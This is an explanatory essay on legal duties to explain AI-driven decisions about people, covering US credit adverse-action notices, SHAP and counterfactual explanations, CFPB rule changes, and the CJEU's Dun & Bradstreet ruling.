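# Should Regulation Require AI to Explain Itself in High-Stakes Decisions?

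## What an explanation requirement asks for, and why it is disputed

An explanation requirement is a legal rule requiring an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in decisions about people to give some account of the system or of what it decided. Lawmakers have written or proposed such rules for lending, hiring, public benefits, medicine and criminal justice, where people can lose a home, a job or their liberty because of a wrong decision. Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the developer that built it. The rules differ a good deal in what the deployer must disclose and to whom, and people who argue about whether AI should "explain itself" often have different duties in mind.

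### One refused loan, four possible duties

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a car loan. A model scores her application using her income, debts, payment history and how long she has lived at her address. The score falls just below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. What must the bank tell her, or anyone else, about the decision?

The bank might only have to tell her that it used AI. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty. Paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to tell people when they are subject to the system's use. The duty does not apply yet. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the same text, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems of this type. Notice has some value because she learns there is a model to ask about,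 but she still doesn't know why the bank turned her down.

A law could instead entitle her to an individual explanation, an account given to or about one person of why a system or institution reached a particular decision. American lenders must give one when they refuse consumer credit, but the duty is modest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling her that hers was too short.

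Model documentation describes a system as a whole: its purpose, data, tested performance and known limits. Colorado's governor signed a law in May 2026 that requires it, alongside other duties owed to consumers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from 1 January 2027 developers must give deployers documents that cover a system's intended uses, the categories of data behind it, its known limitations and instructions for use and human review. These documents go to the bank and don't explain why it rejected her, since they would be the same if it had approved her.

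The law could instead require validation, which means testing a system's accuracy and error rates on cases it was not built on, before and during use. The eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019) sets such a requirement for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from US lenders. If either company makes a credit score a condition of buying a loan, the score must come from a model that has passed the rule's tests. The model must rank borrowers by their risk of default, and a new model must do so more accurately than any score the company already requires. The model must also remain accurate at two or more points in the economic cycle, and the company must assess its effect on fair lending. The rule does not require anyone to explain a particular borrower's score.

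Legislators can combine these duties. The regulation that requires American lenders to give reasons also requires some testing. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a lender whose scoring system uses age as a predictive factor must validate and periodically revalidate the system on the lender's own data. The hard case is a model that passes the tests but produces individual outputs that nobody can explain.

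### Who needs an explanation, and what for

The applicant may want an explanation of the refusal, but so may the loan officer who uses the score, the regulator who supervises the bank and the court that hears the applicant's complaint. An explanation that suits one of them can be useless to another.

The applicant needs a few facts that she can check or act on. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, a study of credit scoring under EU law, Górski (2026) argues that consumers tend to get either too little, such as a bare statement that a "black box" was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their own situation. A regulator could learn a great deal from those weights and from tables of default rates by score and by group, but very little from a letter that reads "length of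 residence", because one letter cannot show how the model treats ten thousand other applicants. The loan officer wants a warning of where the model is weak, for instance on recent immigrants with short credit records, so that she knows when to look past the score.

A court needs to know the actual reason for a decision. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, say the same of people doing forensic and compliance work. But they suggest that for someone merely puzzled by a service robot's odd behaviour, an explanation that is easy to understand may serve better than the true one.

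*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes up Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that an explanation that correctly lists the inputs that mattered does little for someone who cannot use it to challenge the decision or get a mistake corrected. It adds that in India, that person may have to read the list on a basic mobile phone, in a language other than their first.

She might also use an explanation in different ways. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which means arguing that it was wrong and should be revoked, from recourse, which means knowing what to change so that a future decision comes out differently. Górski gives the example of an applicant whom the model would have approved at the age of fifty or younger. She can't become younger, so the explanation offers no recourse, but it does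 reveal that the model counts age against applicants, which she can use in legal proceedings. Advice to cancel some credit cards, by contrast, may get her a loan next year, but it takes for granted that this year's refusal was sound.

Explanations can also help people detect error or discrimination. If the bank's file still lists a debt that the applicant paid off in March, the reason "total debt" gives her cause to ask what the file contains. Discrimination is harder to detect from a single refusal because it usually appears as a pattern across many. For a professional such as the loan officer, the purpose of an explanation is to help judge when to follow the score and when to overrule it. The bank may also have to show that the system as a whole is reliable and fair enough to use on anybody. Individual explanations contribute little to that case, which rests on validation results and model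 documentation that specialists must produce and check.

### Too complex, or kept secret

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose steps from input to output people cannot usefully follow. Some models are opaque because they are too complex. A deep neural network passes a loan applicant's data through many layers of arithmetic, and an engineer who can see every number may still be unable to say why the score was 598 and not 605. A simple model can also be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. Even a one-page scoring table is opaque to the applicant if the company that sold it to the bank refuses to show it.

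Disclosure can remove secrecy without making a complex system understandable. If a legislature orders the vendor to disclose the scoring table, the applicant will be able to read it, but publishing a neural network's weights would not help her. The law can also address secrecy without requiring publication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that under EU data protection law, a company cannot use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse disclosure and must give the information to an authority or court, which decides what the person receives.

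*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates "glass-box" systems, whose learned logic experts can inspect, from black-box systems, whose logic even experts cannot, but treats the difference as one of degree. A statistical formula with thousands of variables can be too complex for anyone to follow, and so can a benefits program with thousands of intersecting rules that officials wrote by hand. Even a rule that is easy to read can have effects that are hard to see. The paper's example is a rule that denies benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women who took maternity leave. Large general-purpose models, such as the chatbots that government offices obtain from outside suppliers, tend to be opaque both because they are complex and because the deployer cannot fully inspect how the supplier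 trained them.

### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its workings explain its decisions. In a points table, the bank might add 40 points for a clean payment history and subtract 15 for less than a year at the present address, and anyone can redo the sum. Short lists of rules and small decision trees work the same way. There are now more ambitious methods too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen of them, including explainable boosting machines, on 216 real-world datasets. Explainable boosting machines learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. The paper reports that methods explicitly designed to produce small, sparse models took significantly longer to train.

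For an opaque model, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a second method produces afterward. One type, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit or blame, so that short residence might account for 40 per cent of a refusal and card debt for another 25. Two common tools are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of a joint effort. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model that holds only for cases close to hers. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) points out that such tools routinely give different answers about which inputs drove a given prediction.

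A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the outcome to change. Lay people understand these explanations easily, and software can search for them without access to the model's internals. But many of them can be true at once. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob had also found, but did not tell her, that the model would have accepted her if she had identified as male.

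A faithful explanation gives the actual reasons for an output, not just plausible ones. An inherently interpretable model supplies one directly. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, and Sheh and Monteath warn that the person who receives it may be unable to tell. Specialists have trouble as well. Selbæk and Hammer propose testing whether a model's predictions can be rebuilt from an explanation, as they should be if it accurately describes how the model uses its inputs. They ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial designs, and found that the best method depended on whether the inputs were related to one another, as income and debt tend to be. SHAP did best on real data with related inputs, while a simpler method that plots the average effect of each input did slightly better where inputs were independent. Some established measures of explanation quality even gave better scores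 to an explanation that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Regulators currently have no agreed tool for enforcing a duty of accurate explanation. Even an accurate explanation can be inadequate, as in Alice's case, where what Bob told her was true of the model but left out what she would most have wanted to know.

### Reasons or proven performance

Supporters of a duty to explain argue that a bank or benefits office with this much power over someone should be able to give her a reason that she can examine and answer. Administrative law in most democracies already holds public bodies to that standard. Górski argues that a lender should provide a legal justification, grounded in the rules that govern the decision, as well as a technical account of how the score arose. Supporters also argue that explanations help people find errors. Validation measures average performance, so a model can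 pass every test and still refuse an applicant over a debt she has paid. She is the person best placed to notice the mistake, provided someone tells her that the debt counted. Rystrøm and colleagues add that when officials cannot inspect a model's logic, they have difficulty ensuring that its decisions consistently meet legal requirements. Supporters also doubt that organisations will volunteer explanations. Górski cites a survey of AI in legal practice in which effectiveness took priority over the need for an explanation, and concludes that without legal pressure a tool only has to work.

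Critics doubt that explanations protect people as well as this suggests. A lender with something to hide can choose what to disclose, and Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure can struggle to tell a cherry-picked counterfactual from an honest one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on "fairwashing", in which a company gives an auditor fair-looking explanations from a stand-in that closely copies an unfair model's predictions. Requiring deployers to use inherently interpretable models would remove the need for post-hoc explanations, but it might reduce accuracy. The size of any loss varies even within one task. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidneys from deceased donors, interpretable rules were essentially as accurate as an opaque model in the more certain cases, and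 most of their extra error came from the less certain ones. Some critics, above all in medicine, where a one-point drop in accuracy can mean more deaths, would therefore accept reliance without explanation, which means acting on a system's output because its record is good, even though nobody can explain that output. They trust validation, which can catch faults that no individual explanation would reveal. Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening model marked down applications that alluded to women's colleges, and no single rule in it contained the bias, as Rystrøm and colleagues observe. To find a fault like that, an auditor has to look at how the model treats many applicants.

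## Credit denials in the United States: a long-standing duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to explain credit denials to applicants since the 1970s, decades before they began scoring applicants with machine learning. As the CFPB recounts in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011.

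Congress intended the notices to serve several purposes, and the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the Senate report and later court decisions on them. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal find it harder to discriminate. An applicant who knows the reason can try to improve her credit (recourse) or correct the lender if it relied on bad information (contestation).

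### Who gets reasons, and what counts as one

The duty covers more than refused applications. A lender also takes "adverse action" when it closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit, although a change that affects all or substantially all accounts of one class doesn't count. Even an informal inquiry can trigger the duty. If someone asks whether she would qualify for a mortgage and the lender says no because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB treats that as a refusal. Once a lender has the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to get them.

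Regulation B requires the reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal" grounds for the decision. A lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. Even if true, neither statement gives her anything she could check.

Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may cite only factors that it actually scored, and it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the denial, even if the factor seems unrelated to repaying a loan. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must tell her so.

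Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons they give must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but a loan officer turns her down, the lender must report what the officer considered, even if the same facts went into her score. If her score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with, for example, a bankruptcy on file, and they must give that fact as the reason.

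A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, which requires the lender's reasons for refusing the loan. The factors explain why the credit bureau's score was low, but the lender may have considered other things besides the score.

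### Choosing the main reasons

A scoring system may use dozens or hundreds of factors, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so the lender has to choose which to report. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can come from all applicants, or only from those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

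The two methods can give different results. A hypothetical bank starts everyone at 500 points, adds one point for each thousand dollars of income, subtracts one for each per cent of their card limits that they have borrowed, and adds ten for each year of credit history. The pass mark is 600. One applicant earns $40,000, has borrowed 80 per cent of his card limits and has two years of credit history, so he scores 480.

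| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall in points | Applicants just above the pass mark | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 80 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Years of history | 2 | 6 | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Total score | 480 | 570 | 90 | 605 | 125 |

He loses the most points on his short credit history when compared with the average applicant, but on card utilisation when compared with people who narrowly passed. The person and the model are the same in both cases, and the bank's arithmetic is correct. The main reason changes because people who narrowly pass have much lower card balances than applicants in general, but their credit histories are not longer.

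The bank could list every factor if there were only three, but with three hundred, the comparison group determines which ones he hears about. It also affects what he does next, since he might respond to "length of credit history" by waiting and to "card utilisation" by paying down his cards. He is 120 points short, and clearing his card balances would gain him only 80. Waiting alone would take twelve years. If his income stayed the same, the quickest way to pass would be to clear his cards and wait four years, but Regulation B does not require the bank to tell him that.

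### The Shapley value

Subtraction works in this example because the score is a simple sum, but many machine-learning models are not sums. SHAP explains them using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort among its participants. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the participants and divides up the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison applicant's score.

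Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's score when the inputs in *S* take the refused applicant's values and all the others take the comparison applicant's values. The Shapley value of input *i* is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ),

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*.

The calculation starts with the average applicant, who scores 570. Changing his income to the refused applicant's lowers the score by 20 to 550. Changing his utilisation as well lowers it by 30 to 520, and changing his credit history to the refused applicant's short one lowers it by 40 to 480. The calculation then repeats these steps for every possible order of the three inputs and averages each input's effect. In this example the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are −20, −30 and −40,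 the same as the shortfalls in the table.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the whole gap. An input that never changes the score gets nothing, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. If the score is the sum of two separate scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in both. These are sensible properties for an explanation, but the proof assumes that the comparison applicant has already been chosen. A bank that uses SHAP still has to make that choice, which determines whether the main reason is short history or card utilisation.

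### Inputs that interact or move together

The reasons for a denial are harder to identify when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the bank deducts an extra 30 points from anyone who earns less than $50,000 and also uses more than 70 per cent of their card limits. The refused applicant now scores 450, which is 120 points below the average applicant. How much of the extra deduction comes from his income, and how much from his card use?

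If we start with the average applicant and change one input at a time, neither low income nor high utilisation triggers the deduction alone, so the effects are still 20 points for income, 30 for utilisation and 40 for history. Short history has the largest effect, and 30 points of the gap remain unexplained. If we instead start with the refused applicant and improve one input at a time, raising his income to the average gains 50 points, lowering his utilisation gains 60, and lengthening his history gains 40. History now has the smallest effect, and the gains add up to 150 points, more than the whole 120-point gap. The Shapley value splits the deduction equally between income and utilisation, which gives 35 for income, 45 for utilisation and 40 for history. These add up to 120, but the equal split is a convention, because both conditions were necessary for the deduction and there is no further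 fact about which of them caused it.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. To calculate *v*(*S*), the tool needs values for the inputs outside *S*. Some versions of SHAP take them from the comparison group without regard to the rest of the applicant's file, which can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Other versions take them from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs in *S*. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can attribute part of the denial to an input that the model never uses.

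For example, a bank using the original formula, without the extra deduction, might also have on file how long each applicant has lived at their address. The formula ignores this figure, which happens to match length of credit history exactly among the bank's applicants. A tool of the second type can infer length of credit history from length of residence, so it splits the 40-point shortfall between them, 20 points each. Card utilisation, at 30 points, becomes the main reason even in the comparison with the average applicant. Length of residence ties with credit history, and if the bank listed it on the notice, it would be citing a factor it never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

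A lender can also miss a major reason if its model splits that reason across several inputs. If the model had four overlapping measures of card use instead of one, the 55-point shortfall in the second comparison might appear as four shortfalls of about 14 points. History and income would then come first on the list, even though card use as a whole lowered the applicant's score the most. The lender can avoid this by grouping related inputs before ranking them, but it has to decide which inputs belong together.

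### How explanation tools perform

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test explanation tools on lending models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) covers tools from seven companies as well as open-source ones, applied to models that predict credit-card default from credit bureau data. For adverse action notices, the researchers checked whether the factors a tool named mattered to the model by changing those factors and seeing how the prediction changed. Some tools did identify factors that mattered. No tool was best for every model and task, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools. This is fairly good news for lenders who want to use complex models lawfully, provided they test the tool on their own model and don't rely on the vendor's assurances.

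Two tools can pass such a test and still name different factors. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included German credit applications and the records of American criminal defendants. They measured whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed. They also interviewed 25 data scientists and found that practitioners commonly settled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Selbæk and Hammer's tests don't provide a better rule, because the best method changed with the data.

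In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that most situations in which the law demands an explanation are adversarial, because the person who gives it and the person who receives it have opposing interests. A lender that has refused someone wants to avoid a complaint, while the applicant may want grounds for one. The lender picks the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and with realistic models there are several defensible options for each. It can try them all and, without lying, send the explanation it likes best. The applicant doesn't see the others. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't deliver the transparency that such laws are meant to provide, and that lawmakers could often achieve their aims better by other means.

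That conclusion seems too strong for American credit law, though the worry behind it is sound. An adverse action notice has a modest purpose, and a lender that names four factors that actually lowered the score has told the applicant something useful, even if a different four would have been equally defensible. However, the lender can avoid naming an awkward factor. The ban on omitting any principal reason should prevent this, but it can work only if "principal" has a fixed meaning. At present, a factor can be principal under one approved comparison and minor under the other. The CFPB could remove some of lenders' freedom to choose by requiring them all to use the same comparison group. Applicants who narrowly passed would be the better choice, since they show what an approval looks like. This would leave lenders that use a points table almost no discretion, but those that use an opaque model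 would still choose how to handle interactions and correlated inputs.

### The CFPB's position on opaque models

In May 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender must give specific reasons for denying credit even if it uses a complex algorithm. It said that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately, and that not understanding its own model is no defense. The circular is a policy statement addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, and it doesn't create legal duties of its own.

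This comes close to banning some models, but it doesn't require lenders to use inherently interpretable ones. In a footnote, the CFPB accepted that lenders might use post-hoc explanations, but noted that these only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". So a lender could use a neural network if it could show that its explanation tool was accurate. The CFPB didn't specify a test or a minimum level of accuracy. That left lenders to decide what counts as accurate, which is the most difficult question given how much the tools disagree.

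In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that it isn't enough to tick the nearest box on the checklist of common reasons for refusal in Regulation B's sample forms. If a model marks an applicant down because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that people in her profession will earn less. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods he bought, rather than just "purchasing history".

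The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines after they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who gets a letter citing "purchasing history" would probably never guess this. If the letter mentions pawn shops, he can argue that he was buying a guitar, and a journalist or a regulator might ask who else shops there. The CFPB also said that specific reasons matter more when lenders use unexpected data, because Regulation B doesn't require them to explain why a factor counts.

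The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 as part of a batch of 67 guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency objected to guidance that adds to companies' compliance costs without going through formal rulemaking. It also said it had less need for guidance because it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. It gave these reasons for the whole batch and didn't identify a legal error in either circular. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

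The duty to give reasons survived, since Congress put it in the statute. Regulation B still requires the reasons to be specific, and the commentary still requires them to match the factors scored. None of these texts makes an exception for complicated models, so a court can adopt the main argument of the 2022 circular just as it could before. Lenders lost the worked examples, which had shown them how specific to be. Refused applicants lost more, because the federal agency best placed to check the notices had announced it would do less checking. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue, although they would first need some reason to think their notices were wrong.

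### The 2026 rule on discriminatory effects

Until 2026, Regulation B also allowed people to challenge a lending policy because of its effects. Under this doctrine, known as disparate impact, a policy that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either has no legitimate justification or could be replaced by a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need. The older commentary explicitly allowed such challenges to neutral factors in credit scoring systems.

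The bank described earlier gives ten points for each year of credit history. If most applicants of one national origin arrived in the country recently, they will score lower than others with the same income and card use. The bank could defend the factor by showing that credit history predicts default. A challenger could reply that a model that stopped counting after five years would predict default just as well and refuse fewer of those applicants. The two sides would need data on outcomes and alternative models to compare, but neither would need to show what the bank's managers intended or explain any individual score.

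On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule stating that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), called it the most significant change to Regulation B since its implementation. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups. Its effective date was 21 July 2026.

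The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but it examined each law separately and has never decided whether ECOA allows them. The CFPB reads ECOA as lacking the kind of language about effects that persuaded the Court in those cases. When the Federal Reserve Board adopted the doctrine in 1977, it relied on legislative history, mainly a Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB concluded that the text was clear enough without that history.

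The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), they respond that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase the Supreme Court used when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law. They add that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination and passed neither. They also argue that the CFPB failed to weigh the evidence of harm. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

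The text gives the CFPB a serious argument, and a court could accept it, but the agency's account of the practical consequences is thinner. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the CFPB expected lenders to save on compliance and perhaps pass some of the savings on to borrowers, but it had no data to estimate the savings. It also acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

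### Can reasons expose discrimination?

The April 2026 rule left the duty to give reasons unchanged, but that duty now matters more because a refused applicant can no longer use Regulation B to challenge a neutral policy for its effects alone. She has to show that the lender discriminated on purpose. The new commentary, which the National Fair Housing Alliance quotes in its complaint, still covers neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that trait.

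Accurate reasons can sometimes help her do this. A letter that cites the applicant's neighborhood, the language of her phone settings or the shops she uses would give a lawyer cause to ask why the lender chose that input and what its staff wrote about it at the time. A stated reason can also look like a pretext, as when a lender refuses a Black applicant for "length of credit history" but approves a white applicant with the same income and a shorter history. But someone has to compare the two files to notice this, and refused applicants can normally see only their own.

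The notices would not help applicants at the bank with the ten-point rule. Every applicant with a short history would receive a letter that truthfully cited it. But an applicant could not learn from hers that the bank refuses people of her national origin twice as often as others, or that a slightly different model would have closed most of that gap. Machine-learning models make this problem more common because they can combine many innocent-looking inputs into a close stand-in for a protected trait without anyone intending it.

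Fewer lenders now have a legal reason to compare outcomes across groups. Mortgage lenders still do, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on disparate impact in housing remains in place, but the incentive has weakened for car loans and credit cards. Bank supervisors also examine models, but mainly for soundness, and a model can predict defaults well while producing large disparities. The two testing companies in the Washington lawsuit allege that they have already lost work because lenders are requesting fewer checks for disparities, or none. The companies have a financial stake in the case, but the rule was bound to have some effect of this kind, since the CFPB itself counted lower monitoring costs among the rule's benefits.

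Reasons could help more if regulators collected them in bulk. From a table of how often a lender cites each reason, by race and sex, regulators might find that "length of credit history" accounts for most of the gap between two groups, and investigators would know where to look for a better model. The CFPB has moved in the opposite direction here too. Its earlier rule on small-business lending would have required lenders to report their reasons for denial along with demographic data, but the agency removed denial reasons from the required data on 1 May 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page.

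## The European court ruling on an unexplained credit score

In the European Union (EU), the main right to an explanation comes from data protection law. It covers decisions, about credit or anything else, that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right existed. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that it does. The case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began with a phone contract worth €10 a month.

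### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores to other businesses. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

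The company had sent CK only a score and a statement that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing it, refused to. They thought the company had already met its obligations, although it had sent CK nothing new since the ruling.

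CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court, which suspected that the company's information was wrong as well as vague. The score she had received indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one used to deny her the contract.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to help decide what the company should hand over. The expert's minimum list included the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex, along with the mathematical formula and the value CK received for each factor. It also included the ranges within which different data received the same value. If the formula treated everyone aged 30 to 39 alike, for example, CK would need to know that to recalculate the score.

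She would also need to know whether the company had really used that formula, so the expert wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. But such a list could reveal other people's data, and the company regarded its method as a trade secret. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required.

### A disputed right

The ruling concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of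 view and contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

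In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave nobody a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In their view, Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, Loredan (2026) describes whether the right exists as the main point of contention in research on the subject.

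National courts often took the narrower view. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases, not how those weights affected the result for a particular person. Courts in several countries also held that people weren't entitled to enough detail to recalculate their scores.

Credit agencies also argued that they only sold a score and the bank made the decision. That would have put the agency outside Article 22, while the bank usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Dun & Bradstreet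 could therefore owe CK an explanation even though the mobile phone operator had turned her down.

The right still applies in narrower circumstances than the American one. Regulation B requires reasons for a credit refusal whether a person or a computer made it, but Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer makes a real decision and the score is only one factor. Two newer EU laws, the revised Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act, also cover some decisions in which people take part.

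### What the court decided

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which differs slightly in meaning across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. In English and German the word can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information should have all of these qualities.

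The court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't know the reasons for it. It therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data.

The word "actually" matters for CK because if the Vienna court confirms that the company used a different profile from the one it described, she can demand to see the real one. The company must then also explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the score it sent her.

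The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its system is too complicated. The CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, took a similar position on American lenders, but the CJEU's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

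The European court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. It didn't adopt the expert's list. The opening words of Article 15(1) already entitle people to see the personal data a company holds about them, so checking that data is a separate matter.

The ruling also requires a company claiming trade secrecy to show the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. An Austrian statute had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the statute was incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't decide the outcome of every case in advance.

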